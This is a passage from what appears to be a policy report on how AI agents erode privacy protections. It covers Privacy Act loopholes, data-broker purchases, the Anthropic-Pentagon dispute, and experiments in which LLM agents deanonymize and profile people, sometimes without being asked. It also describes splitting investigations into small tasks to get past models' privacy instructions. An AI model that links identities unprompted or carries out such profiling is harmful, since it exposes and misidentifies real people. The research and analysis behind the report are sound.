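The government denies that it is building a "master database", and an agent that queries separate systems doesn't need one. CDT's report therefore defines data consolidation by what officials can do with the data. In the definition quoted by StateScoop's *Governments must consider risks to privacy, civil rights before consolidating data*, agencies consolidate data when they combine sources so that someone can analyze or view them "as a whole". CDT calls a merged database a "warehouse" and a set of separate databases that other agencies can search a "federated system". It found that a federated system can do much of what a warehouse does and raises similar dangers, although it doesn't put all the data in one place for a hacker to steal.

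Suppose a DHS official wants to know where Ruth Dale, a US citizen, will be on Tuesday morning. The housing department has Dale's address. Medicare has claims for dialysis every Tuesday at one of two clinics, and the veterans' department has a record of the rides it pays for. An AI agent with a login to all three systems reads the files and replies that Dale will be at the Elm Street clinic at eight. The agent saves nothing, and the official sees only that one-line reply.

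The Privacy Act forbids disclosure "by any means of communication", so a one-line answer drawn from Dale's Medicare file should count as a disclosure, just as a copy of the file would. The table lists the Act's main provisions.

| Provision | Does the question about Dale trigger it? | How an agency could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Covers citizens and lawful permanent residents | Yes | Ask about other foreigners, whom the act does not protect |
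| Applies to a system of records | Yes, if staff look people up by name | Search by traits in a system that nobody searches by name |
| Consent before disclosure | Yes, once a fact from one agency reaches another | Rely on an exception, such as a routine use |
| Log of disclosures | Yes, for disclosures between agencies | Keep the search within the agency that holds the record |
| Public notice of a new system | Not if the agent saves nothing | Show the answer once and delete it |
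| Matching rules of 1988 | No, because the purpose has nothing to do with benefits, related debts or the federal payroll | Stay away from those purposes |
| Ban on records of how people use First Amendment rights | No, but a question about protests or worship would | Tie the search to an authorized law enforcement activity |

Most of the difficulty lies in the exceptions. One allows routine uses, which each agency lists for itself, and a single published entry can cover any number of queries. The exception for law enforcement is stricter, because the head of the requesting agency must write to the agency that holds the record, specifying the portion wanted and the investigation it is for. This requirement limited the number of requests when one person had to draft each letter and another had to read it. An agent could draft 10,000 such letters overnight, and if another agent approved them,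 the requirement would still be law but would no longer limit the number of requests.

Another exception lets an agency's own employees see records they need for their duties. DOGE staff often held positions at several agencies at once, so they could argue that they were employees of each. An AI agent with a separate account at every agency would also raise the question of who counts as an employee, because the act does not specify whether software can be one, or whose employee it would be.

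The act also does little to address what lawful disclosures can reveal when combined. DHS might obtain Dale's address, treatment schedule and rides, each under a valid exception, and together they would show when Dale is away from home. Lawyers call this combining of individually harmless facts aggregation, or the mosaic effect. Trahan's office points out that the act defines a record by the identifying details it contains, and does not directly address information that becomes revealing only when linked. In GAO's *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance* (2026), a panel of experts warned that AI may expose sensitive information in raw data sets.

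Searches by trait are another weak point. A federal commission in the 1970s described how the Veterans Administration had produced lists of names for another agency by searching for a psychiatric diagnosis, age and other attributes. Trahan's office thinks questions in ordinary language create a similar gap, since an official can ask an agent for everyone who fits a description. Files in which staff also look people up by name are already a system of records, so the gap matters more for new collections that nobody has indexed by name.

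The timing of public notice may matter more than any of these gaps. Federal courts have held that records form a "system of records" under the Privacy Act only if the agency actually retrieves them by name, not merely because it could. An agency could therefore connect an AI agent to a large store of unindexed documents without notifying the public, as long as nobody had yet used the agent to look someone up, so the public may learn of this ability only after officials have begun to use it.

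SAVE is a real test of the same design, although it uses ordinary matching instead of an AI agent. Social Security keeps its own files, and a state gets back only a short answer. The district court still found that the exchanges violated the Privacy Act, which suggests that avoiding a combined database is a weak legal defense. The government won its reprieve by relying on a different statute, which covers only citizenship and immigration status and so would not help an official who wanted Dale's dialysis schedule.

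### Buying data instead of sharing it

An agency can avoid many of these rules by buying information from a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal data. The Privacy Act limits disclosures by federal agencies, so it does not cover a sale by a private company. In *Vectors for Federal Access to Personal Data*, Bowman and Dwyer (2026) treat data brokers and state records as two of the main routes by which the federal government gets personal data.

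The Constitution has not stopped agencies from buying personal data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week or more of a customer's location history. Some agencies have taken the view that the ruling does not apply when they buy location data that is for sale to anyone. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required a warrant or court order for many such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. Trahan's office calls the purchases a "sprawling and opaque practice" and proposes that the government approve data products centrally, as it now does with cloud services.

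The Privacy Act can apply to purchased data once an agency holds it under a person's name. But brokers often sell location data under a phone's advertising ID, without a name. To find the name, someone has to see where the phone is overnight, find out who lives there and rule out the other residents. Experiments are needed to measure how cheaply agents can do this linking.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

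The government's freedom to buy such data was central to a 2026 dispute over how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic's contract terms barred the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) from using Claude for "mass surveillance of Americans" or "lethal autonomous warfare". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree, and the company refused on February 26.

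The department said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful missions the military may carry out. A democratic argument supports this position, since voters can replace a government but not a company's executives. Anthropic relied in its answer on Amodei's point that the government may lawfully buy such records and have AI piece them together. If he is right, a promise to obey the law would not rule out the conduct that worries the company most.

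OpenAI, a rival company, reached an agreement with the department within days. It accepted lawful use as the general standard, with stated limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Critics objected that the surveillance clause did little more than repeat existing law, and OpenAI added stronger wording in early March. The new clause barred intentional surveillance of Americans, including tracking them with purchased personal data. OpenAI also said intelligence agencies within the department, such as the National Security Agency, could not use its models under that contract. These terms go further than the statutes. But it is debatable whether "intentional" surveillance covers Americans who turn up in a search aimed at someone else, and the public has no right to enforce a contract between a company and the military.

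On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked related measures that month, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public stance. But on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the department's decision to exclude Claude, as reported in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk covered by the procurement law. The technology trade group CCIA complained that the decision widens the definition of a supply chain risk and creates uncertainty for contractors.

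The ruling makes suppliers' contracts a weaker substitute for law, because a company that insists on a limit now knows that the government can exclude it and that a court may side with the government. The ruling did not decide whether mass surveillance with purchased data is legal.

### Estonia's linked records

Estonia is a test case for whether separation is necessary. Every resident has a single identification number, and agencies have exchanged data through X-Road since 2001. Each agency keeps its own database, as in CDT's federated model. When one agency queries another, X-Road checks that it has permission, encrypts the exchange, and adds a signature and a time stamp so that neither side can later deny it. The law discourages agencies from asking people for facts that the state already has. Estonians can see on a government website which institutions have looked at their data in many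 of the main registers, and they can complain to an independent data protection authority.

American law has a weaker version of the same check. The Privacy Act requires agencies to log disclosures to one another and to show the log to the person concerned, but that person has to ask each agency separately and can't see disclosures made for law enforcement. Under Estonia's arrangement, Dale might find out that someone at DHS had opened a Medicare file, and could ask why.

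Estonia's experience is good evidence that a democracy can link its records for decades without using them for mass persecution. It also suggests that Americans could have much of the convenience the White House promises without opening nearly every unclassified record to officials. It is weaker evidence about a government that wants to abuse its records. An access log can deter a police officer from looking up a neighbor out of curiosity, but only if someone independent can act on what it records. The Dutch registers were also useful and well run until an occupier took control of them.

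Logs and permissions also don't stop every attack on a federated system. In 2021 a hacker exploited a flaw in an Estonian government service and downloaded the identity photos of about 286,000 people from a state database, without needing a central store of everyone's records.

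## The cost of finding and linking scattered information

Estonian agencies can pull up a person's records with a single identification number. When records don't share a number, someone has to find them, read them and decide which ones describe the same person. This work gives people practical obscurity, the protection they have when information about them is available but takes too much work to find or link. Practical obscurity is a latent structural constraint, since nobody created it to protect privacy. In 2026 several groups of researchers measured how much of it remains when AI agents do the work.

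### How obscurity entered the law

The term became part of American law with the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *DOJ v. Reporters Comm. for Free Press* (1989). A CBS correspondent and a journalists' group had asked the FBI for its "rap sheet" on Charles Medico, a list of any arrests, charges and convictions. A state commission had linked his family's company to organized crime, and the company had allegedly won defense contracts through a corrupt congressman. The journalists wanted only entries that were already public record somewhere.

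The justices unanimously sided with the FBI. They held that a private citizen's interest in the "practical obscurity" of a rap sheet is strongest when the information is in a government compilation that reveals little about the government's own conduct. A collection of public facts can therefore deserve more privacy than each fact does separately.

The ruling protected Medico from journalists but not from the FBI, which had already compiled the sheet and could keep using it. *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989), in a U.S. Department of Justice newsletter, called the ruling a "strikingly broad victory for the Government." The ruling also made it harder for reporters to investigate a possible case of corruption. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the FBI released the files on Medico's brothers after they died, but it never had to release Medico's own.

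In *US v. Jones* (2012), U.S. Supreme Court Justice Samuel Alito applied similar reasoning to the police. Officers had attached a GPS tracker to a Jeep and recorded its movements for 28 days. All nine justices agreed that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, but the majority relied on the fact that officers had physically attached the device. Alito, writing for four justices, thought the attachment trivial and objected to the four weeks of tracking.

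Before computers, Alito wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical." Following a car for four weeks would have taken a large team, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, so the police would have done it only in an unusually important case. Even with the radio beepers of the 1980s, officers had to stay close by. In one earlier case, they lost the signal and found it about an hour later with the help of a helicopter.

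Alito concluded that long-term tracking violates people's expectations in most investigations, because they had never expected the police to record every trip. He also recognized that a test based on expectations stops protecting people if they get used to a new technology and come to expect the police to track them. He thought legislators were better placed to set the rules.

### What it costs to follow someone

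Alito gave no figures for the cost of tracking. Two years later, in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated what it would cost for federal agents to secretly follow one suspect, assuming each agent costs $50 an hour.

| Method | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents on foot | $250 | $168,000 |
| Five cars | $275 | $184,800 |
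| One car with a radio beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device | $0.36 | $240 |
| Location data from the phone company | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

GPS tracking is cheap because nobody has to follow the car. Of the $240, $200 pays for four hours of human agents' time to fit and remove the device, and the rest is a monthly service fee. The estimates leave out equipment and the time someone later spends studying the data. Leaving out that time hid a real limit on mass tracking in 2014, since a month of one person's movements is of little use until someone interprets it. AI agents can also do much of this interpretation.

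Bankston and Soltani proposed a rule for courts: if a new technique makes surveillance at least ten times cheaper than the old one, using it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the Fourth Amendment should apply. The rule fits the Supreme Court's earlier decisions. The Court had allowed police to use beepers on public roads, and beepers cut the cost of secretly following a car by only a little more than half. Over 28 days, tracking with a beeper costs nearly 300 times as much as tracking with GPS.

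They admit the tenfold line is somewhat arbitrary. The result also depends on how long the surveillance lasts. By their figures, a beeper costs $200 to fit and remove plus $105 for each hour of driving, while GPS costs $240 however long the agents use it. GPS therefore becomes ten times cheaper only after about 21 hours, so the rule would allow an afternoon of GPS tracking without a warrant. It would also miss a series of smaller savings, since three generations of technology that each cut the cost fivefold would make surveillance 125 times cheaper without triggering the rule.

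The law professor Orin Kerr objects to judging surveillance by its total effect. Courts traditionally consider each step the police took separately and ask whether it was a search. Under the "mosaic theory", which Alito's opinion resembles, they would consider all the steps together. Kerr (2012), in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, argues that this breaks with the basic structure of the law and raises many hard questions, and that courts can address the underlying worry with the traditional method. One of these questions, according to a post on Lawfare, is how much aggregation is too much. The post also describes one judge's reasoning for rejecting the theory as "0+0+0", meaning that if no single observation is a search, adding them up does not produce one.

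Kerr also pointed out that few people know how common any kind of surveillance is, so their expectations are a poor basis for law. Bankston and Soltani can answer this objection, because courts can check costs without asking what anyone expected. But a judge applying a cost rule would still have to decide which steps to add together. If an AI agent makes 40 lookups in six databases over a month, for two investigations, a court could count one search, two or 40. Agents make this problem worse because they normally make a long series of small lookups.

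Kerr accepts that legal limits on the police should tighten when technology gives them more power, and Bankston and Soltani built on his theory of how courts do this. The dispute is over method, and lower courts are split on it. Tokson (2020), in *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter*, reports that some accept the mosaic theory and others reject it. For now, Americans cannot count on the Constitution to replace the protection they lose when technology makes scattered information easier to find and link.

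### The steps in linking records

Linking records is harder than following a car because it involves several kinds of work. Suppose a city bus company wants to know which of its 2,000 employees writes an anonymous blog about faulty brakes.

| Step | What the company has to do | What an AI agent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Get the personnel office to release shift rosters | Nothing |
| Finding sources | Discover that the blogger also posts on a cycling forum | Cheap for anything online or connected to the agent |
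| Reading free text | Notice mentions of night shifts, a move from Ohio and a broken wrist | Very cheap |
| Matching identities | Compare these details with 2,000 employees | Cheap, with some errors |
| Resolving conflicts | Explain why the blog says ten years of service and the roster says eight | Cheap if another record has the answer |
| Drawing inferences | Work out from the posting times when the blogger is alone in the depot | Cheap, but hard to check |

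Computers could already do some of the matching. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites older research showing that zip code, birth date and sex together single out 87% of Americans. Four places and times are enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records, so removing names from purchased location data gives little protection.

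But the older methods needed tables in which each fact had its own column. A blog post about a broken wrist has no columns, so a person had to read it. Reading also held up the Texas license office. Language models remove most of the work of reading, and they can then compare two loosely worded descriptions much as an investigator would.

Permission remains a barrier, because an agent cannot read a roster that the personnel office won't release, even though reading now takes little effort. But once someone has given the agent a login, it may not have to ask again for each new question. Some conflicts also remain hard to resolve. If the person spent the missing two years with a contractor that kept no records, someone has to call a former manager, who may ask why the company wants to know.

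### Putting names to anonymous accounts

Lermen and colleagues tested whether agents could identify people on the open web from start to finish. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers already knew who they were. They summarized each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and asked an agent with web search to work out who the person was.

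The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Of the answers it gave, 90% were right (its precision), and it found 67% of all findable people (its recall). Each profile cost between $1 and $4. To limit misuse, the researchers published neither the agent nor its exact instructions.

These users had not tried to hide, and the researchers say most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify. The agent did worse on two smaller sets of Reddit users, identifying 25% to 52% of people with a precision of 72% to 90%. The researchers also tried interviews with 125 scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. They ran the agent on the 33 scientists who discussed their past research. Checking by hand, they judged that it named two incorrectly and nine correctly, or 27% of the 33 and 7% of all 125. The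 interviews are a more realistic test because they had been edited to protect the participants, although nobody can fully verify the matches.

The researchers then built a system to handle large numbers of accounts without searching the web for each one. Starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles, it looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. One model summarized the accounts, a similarity search produced a shortlist, and stronger models compared the candidates and estimated how likely the best match was to be right. When the researchers set the confidence threshold so that 99% of the system's matches would be correct, it found 45.1% of the people. An older method that compared fixed fields, such as employers and cities, found 0.1%.

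Most of the improvement came from the final comparison. With the similarity search alone, recall at the same precision was only 4.4%. The stronger models replaced the work of an investigator, whose judgment used to be needed to decide whether two descriptions fit the same person. According to Lermen and colleagues, the models find clues that a skilled investigator would also find, but make it affordable to look for them in everyone's posts.

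The gap between 45.1% and 0.1% somewhat exaggerates the new system's general advantage, because the older method was adapted from one designed for film ratings. In a test closer to that original purpose, the researchers split the activity of 9,781 Reddit users between a large film forum and several smaller ones, and tried to match the halves using only the films each person had discussed. At 99% precision, the new system found 2.8% of users and the old one found none. People who had said more were far easier to find, so obscurity still protects those who write little, at least for now. At 90% precision, the new system matched 3.1% of users with one film in common between the halves, and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

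### Building profiles of named people

An organization often knows someone's name and wants to learn more about them. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system to do this and tested it on 30 consenting researchers, all first authors at a recent computer science conference. The system started with only a name and an employer. It searched the web, kept the pages that seemed to be about the right person, extracted facts and images, and used what it found to choose the next search.

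Chen and colleagues report that their system can profile a person with over 90% accuracy within ten minutes for less than $3, but these figures come from different versions of the system. The version that cost under $3 used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, took about 21 minutes per person, and found 96 facts on average, 93% of them correct. A version using OpenAI's GPT-4o took about five minutes and found 70 facts with 92% accuracy, but it refused to profile 30% of the people.

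Human experts took 18 minutes per person and made no mistakes, but they found only 15 facts. At $50 an hour, their work would cost about $15 per person. The system was only about five times cheaper per person, which would not meet Bankston and Soltani's tenfold test, but it was nearly 30 times cheaper per correct fact, which would. The test doesn't specify which measure to use, so a court applying it would have to choose. The system also produced about seven false statements about each person, which someone using the profile might not notice.

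In a second test, 30 volunteers from more varied backgrounds checked their own profiles. The profiles averaged 68 facts each, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them. For one volunteer, the system had found a social media account about a hobby through a personal homepage. Its posts were tagged at cafes near the volunteer's work in one city on weekdays and in a second city on weekends. The system used these posts and a series of restaurant reviews to infer the volunteer's weekly commute, the location of the family home and a likely range of income. No single post contained any of this information, and the volunteer confirmed it was right.

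### Identifying people by accident

In those experiments, someone had always asked the AI to identify or profile a person. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, also tested whether agents link records when nobody asks them to. They created pairs of ten-record tables. One table in each pair was anonymous, and exactly one person appeared in both. They then asked the agents an ordinary business question that required both tables, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more.

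Anthropic's Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 46 of 60 cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5 did so in 8. When the researchers asked the agents to find anyone who appeared in both tables, the counts rose to 55 and 51. A person is easier to spot among ten records than among ten million, so accidental identification could happen much less often in a real office. Still, the result is a problem for rules based on purpose, because an analyst might ask an agent for a statistic and get back a name, even though nobody in the office had decided to look for one.

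Ko and colleagues also repeated two famous cases. One was from 2008, when researchers matched supposedly anonymous Netflix ratings to people's public film reviews. Ko and colleagues gave agents a few ratings from one person, with some scores and dates altered, and asked them to find that person among 1,000 Netflix users. With only two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time and Claude 4.5 53.3%, compared with 56.0% for the original method, or 60.2% with a looser setting. With eight ratings, all of them succeeded at least 97% of the time. For data in neat tables, agents often do no better than older software. Their advantage is that nobody has to design a method for each new data set.

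The other case used search histories rather than a neat table. The internet company AOL had released them in 2006 with its users' names removed. Ko and colleagues chose 40 histories rich in local and professional details, and an agent with web access identified 10 people whom the researchers could confirm from public evidence. They had picked the 40 from about 1.6 million, so the result is weak evidence of how many AOL users an agent could identify. In a test on 30 conversations from ChatGPT logs with the names masked, the agent identified one person.

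Instructions to respect privacy gave mixed results. In the experiment with small tables, an instruction not to link people cut Claude 4.5's accidental identifications from 77% to 7%, and it completed almost as many ordinary tasks. When a user named a target, the instruction cut identifications from 98% to 3%, but Claude's task completion fell from 99% to 45%. Chen and colleagues found that a similar instruction blocked almost nothing. Their system divides an investigation into small clerical jobs, such as scoring a search result or extracting facts from a page, and none of these jobs looks like an invasion of privacy. An organization that wants the names can also leave the instruction out.

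### What a million dollars buys

Suppose an organization has $1 million to identify the people behind a large number of pseudonymous accounts. Lermen and colleagues say this could take a human investigator hours per account, but they did not time anyone, so the first row of the table assumes four hours at $50 an hour. The second row uses the 18 minutes that Chen and colleagues measured.

| Method | Cost per account | Accounts examined for $1 million |
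|---|---|---|
| Investigator, four hours | $200 | 5,000 |
| Investigator, 18 minutes | about $15 | about 66,000 |
| Agent at $4 | $4 | 250,000 |
| Agent at $1 | $1 | 1,000,000 |

For the same money, the agent examines 50 to 200 times as many accounts under the four-hour assumption, but only 4 to 15 times as many under the 18-minute figure. The lower estimate is probably too low for this task, because Chen's experts already knew each person's name and employer. Neither comparison includes the cost of building the system, collecting the accounts or doing anything with the results.

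In both cases the agent changes who is worth investigating. If a name is worth $10 to the organization, neither investigator is worth paying for, but the agent is. People who once complained about their employer or posted a rude comment about a mayor lose their protection.

### How many people an agent would wrongly name

If the error rate in the test on 338 users held, a search of 100,000 accounts would name about 66,900 people correctly and 7,400 incorrectly, and would give no name for the other 25,700 or so. About one name in ten would be wrong, and each wrong name could belong to a real person unconnected to the account.

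The error rate could be much higher in practice. In the test, the researchers knew that every user had a public profile for the agent to find, but the owners of many real accounts do not. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect of this on precision:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of accounts that have a match. T is the share of those accounts that the system matches correctly, and M is the share it matches to the wrong person. F is the share of accounts without a match for which it names someone anyway.

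In the test, the agent named the right person for 66.9% of accounts (T) and the wrong person for 7.4% (M), so 90% of the names it gave were correct. The test doesn't show how often the agent would name someone for an account that has no match (F). If that rate is also 7.4%, and only one account in ten has a match, precision falls from 90% to about 47%. Among 100,000 accounts, the agent would name about 6,700 people correctly and 7,400 incorrectly.

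An organization can reduce these errors by accepting only the highest-confidence matches. In another of Lermen and colleagues' experiments, the system could keep 90% precision even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, but it then found only about 9% of the matches. Among 100,000 accounts, it would find about one of the ten that had a match.

The organization could also pay people to check the results. The search of 100,000 accounts would cost between $100,000 and $400,000 and produce about 74,300 names. Having an investigator spend an hour on each name would add another $3.7 million. The total would still be far less than the $20 million it would cost to have investigators spend four hours on each account, but most of it would go toward avoiding false accusations. An organization that does not mind accusing the wrong people can skip the checks and save that money. Those people then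 bear the harm, as the Texas voter Anthony Nel did.

### From public websites to government files

These experiments used public websites, published data sets, invented tables and masked ChatGPT logs, and none gave an agent access to government files. Some of the work would be easier for an official, because agency records usually contain real names and birth dates, and sometimes a Social Security number. Much of the matching therefore needs no AI. DHS, for example, checked voters with ordinary software. AI is more useful for the free text in government files, such as case notes, complaints and court orders.

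Getting access to agency records would be harder. An agent can open a public web page without asking anyone, but an agency may refuse to share its records or keep them in a system the agent cannot reach. The experiments are therefore good evidence that reading and matching have become cheap, but weak evidence of how quickly an official could assemble a file from several agencies. Their cost figures will probably soon be outdated, because newer models tend to do the same work for less.

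Making scattered information easier to link also helps people with little power. Someone who receives threats from an anonymous account could find out who is sending them without hiring an investigator, though a stalker could use the same method to find a victim who has moved away. Chen and colleagues helped volunteers use their own profiles to request deletions, and some of the original pages and their copies were removed.

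Journalists would benefit too. The 1989 ruling let the FBI withhold Charles Medico's rap sheet, but reporters could still look for his convictions one by one in courthouse records. Where those records are now online, an agent could search them in an afternoon, and reporters would no longer need the FBI's compilation.

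## Rules that keep information apart inside agencies and companies

An AI agent can search only the records that someone has opened to it. In a large organization, written rules usually determine which records those are by dividing information and powers into compartments, each open only to people whose task requires it. Organizations create compartments deliberately, but many have also relied on practical obscurity to protect files left open by mistake.

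Need-to-know rules limit who may see information. A hospital may open a patient's chart only to the staff treating that patient, so that a clerk can't look up a neighbor's diagnosis. Separation of duties keeps one person from completing a transaction alone, which makes fraud harder. At Barings, a British bank, the trader Nick Leeson also ran the office that settled his trades, and he used both roles to hide losses of more than £800 million until the bank collapsed in 1995.

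Purpose limitation, which also underlies the Privacy Act, restricts how data is used, even by people who are allowed to see it. Facebook once took phone numbers that users had given to secure their accounts and used them for friend suggestions and advertising. According to Vice, the company eventually had to stop after journalists and academic researchers caught it.

A computer can enforce a need-to-know rule by blocking access to a file, and separation of duties by requiring a second person's approval. Rules about why someone may use a record are harder to enforce, because the same employee may open the same record for a permitted reason or a forbidden one.

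### The wall before September 2001

Intelligence is the hardest case for rules that keep information apart, because a rule that protects sources and suspects can also keep a warning from the people who could act on it. US officials spoke of "the wall" between FBI agents who gathered intelligence and the agents and prosecutors who built criminal cases.

The wall grew out of abuses in COINTELPRO, an FBI program that ran from 1956 to 1971. According to *Counterterrorism Evolves*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, the FBI spied on people its director, J. Edgar Hoover, wanted to discredit, including Martin Luther King Jr., and authorized unlawful wiretaps. Hoover felt accountable only to the president, and the FBI kept the program in a compartment, hidden for years from everyone who might have stopped it. The public learned the extent of the spying after his death, from investigations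 by Congress and journalists.

In 1978 Congress began requiring court approval for surveillance of foreign agents inside the United States. These intelligence warrants require evidence that the target works for a foreign power, rather than the evidence of a crime needed for an ordinary warrant. To keep prosecutors from using intelligence warrants to avoid that requirement, courts insisted that the "primary purpose" of the surveillance be gathering foreign intelligence.

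In July 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno issued procedures for passing such intelligence to prosecutors. The procedures required sharing and regulated how it was done, but officials soon treated them almost as a ban. The Justice Department office that presented surveillance requests to the court made itself the only channel to prosecutors, although the procedures gave it no such role. It threatened to stop presenting the FBI's requests if it lost control of the flow of information. The FBI's deputy director warned agents that too much sharing could end a career. Agents came to believe they could not give criminal investigators any intelligence, even when it had nothing to do with the 1978 law.

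The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red* describes the consequences in the summer of 2001. On June 11, analysts from the FBI and CIA met New York FBI agents investigating the bombing of the USS Cole, an American warship. An FBI analyst showed the agents surveillance photographs that included Khalid al-Mihdhar, a future hijacker. A CIA analyst at the meeting knew that Mihdhar had an American visa. Nobody asked him what he knew, and he later said he was not authorized to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Mihdhar received a new visa on June 13 and flew to New York on July 4.

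In late August, Jane and a colleague learned that Mihdhar had entered the country. One of the Cole investigators wanted to join the search, but Jane told him that the wall excluded him because he worked on criminal cases. He replied angrily that "someday someone will die." The FBI assigned the search to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. Jane had marked the search "routine", which gave him 30 days.

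The Commission thought the FBI might have found Mihdhar and a second hijacker, Nawaf al-Hazmi, with more people, a different approach and some luck. Both men were using their real names. Detaining them could have derailed the plot.

But the written rules did not require Jane to exclude the investigator. The Cole case already covered a search for Mihdhar, and the National Security Agency had approved passing on the information that Jane thought she had to withhold. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a Commission staff study concluded that there was "no legal reason why the information could not have been shared." The study rejected Attorney General John Ashcroft's testimony that the 1995 procedures were to blame.

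The damage came from frightened officials applying a modest rule much more broadly than it required. The 9/11 Commission pointed out that staff risked criminal, civil or internal penalties for sharing too much, but no punishment for sharing too little. Under those incentives, people will tend to extend even a well-drafted barrier beyond its purpose. A contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, recalled once supporting the wall as a "rather harmless" way to protect defendants. The staff study suggests that the problem was how broadly officials applied the wall, since they could have passed on the warning about Mihdhar and still kept the protection for defendants.

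Even within one agency, people failed to connect some clues. In the spring of 2001 the CIA was studying reports about someone called Mukhtar who was evidently involved in planning attacks. In June it received a report that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed was recruiting people to travel to the United States. On August 28 its Bin Ladin unit received a cable saying that Mohammed's nickname was Mukhtar, but no one linked this to the earlier reports. The FBI's head of counterterrorism told the Commission that he wished he had had 500 analysts working on the Bin Ladin threat instead of two.

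AI agents would probably have helped here. An agent reading every cable could have matched the nickname to the name within minutes, without anyone having to ask the right question at a meeting. But with so many threats that summer, it would also have produced many other matches, and someone would still have had to decide which to pursue.

### Wider sharing and the WikiLeaks disclosures

The Patriot Act and a court ruling dismantled the wall after the attacks, The Washington Times (2004) reported. The Commission wanted a broader change, from need-to-know to a culture of "need-to-share". It argued that a need-to-know rule assumes officials can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. Under its proposal, each agency would keep its own database but let other agencies search it, subject to access rules and a record of every query. CDT now warns about essentially this federated system.

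Congress created a director of national intelligence and a National Counterterrorism Center in 2004. It also ordered the agencies to share information on terrorism, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The NZ Herald reported that the number of people with access to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for secret information, rose to between 500,000 and 600,000. The State Department also put its diplomatic cables on the network.

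The access rules did not keep pace. Computerwoche's *Senators question how WikiLeaks breach happened* reports that Patrick Kennedy, a State Department official, told a Senate hearing that his department shared diplomatic information with 65 other agencies. The department let each agency control its own staff's access because Kennedy thought it would be a "grave mistake" for diplomats to decide which workers at other agencies should see the information. A defense official said the military had accepted the risk in Iraq for the sake of speed.

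In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army private doing intelligence work in Iraq, used her broad access to copy hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents onto CDs, then gave them to WikiLeaks, an anti-secrecy website. The leak exposed a great deal of ordinary diplomacy, including many cables about countries with no part in the Iraq war. It also exposed a killing that had been kept secret from the public. Scientific American reported that the material included a video of an American helicopter killing a group of people in Iraq, two of them journalists.

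The Pentagon responded partly with separation of duties. According to the reporter Jared Serbu, it disabled copying to discs and drives on 88% of the computers on its secret network. Copying was still possible at designated kiosks that took two people to operate. Analysts could still read widely, but one person could no longer easily carry off an archive. The government also restricted who could read the shared material, which did more to limit useful sharing. According to Reuters (2013), Susan Swart, a former State Department official, testified that tightening access had undone the benefits the system was meant to provide.

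Controls on copying may work less well against someone with an AI agent. Manning needed discs because the value lay in the whole archive. An agent could read 250,000 cables and summarize in two pages what they say about one ambassador or informant, and a person could photograph that summary on the screen or remember it.

### Banks and the Facebook case

Companies also divide information, sometimes because the law makes them. An investment banker advising on a secret takeover knows that the target's share price will probably rise, and a trader at the same bank could profit by buying first. Since 1988, American law has required securities firms to keep and enforce written policies against the misuse of inside information. Banks typically put bankers and traders in separate offices with separate file permissions, and let compliance staff decide when someone in one group may see the other's information.

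Information barriers inside banks have been weakest where the bank gained from breaching them. In 2003 ten large firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle charges over their research. Regulators found that investment bankers had influenced analysts who were supposed to give investors independent advice.

In February 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited Facebook from combining people's Facebook data with data from its other services, such as WhatsApp and Instagram, or from outside websites without their voluntary consent. It ruled that Facebook had abused its dominant position by making people accept this combination as a condition of using Facebook. Each service could still collect its own data. Lawyers have called this remedy internal unbundling because it separates the data without breaking up the company.

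Facebook, now Meta, challenged the decision, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice. In July 2023 the court held that a competition authority may consider breaches of data protection law when it decides whether a company has abused its dominance. It added that users must be free to refuse data uses that the service doesn't need and still use the service. The company should offer them an equivalent version without that processing, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

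By then the EU had already written a similar rule into the Digital Markets Act, which covers the largest platforms. Lupacchini (2026), in *Assessing the Digital Markets Act's Effectiveness*, treats Article 5(2) as codifying the German approach. The article prohibits a platform from combining personal data across its services unless the user consents, and the platform must offer users who refuse a less personalized but equivalent version. Regulators no longer have to prove an abuse of dominance before acting.

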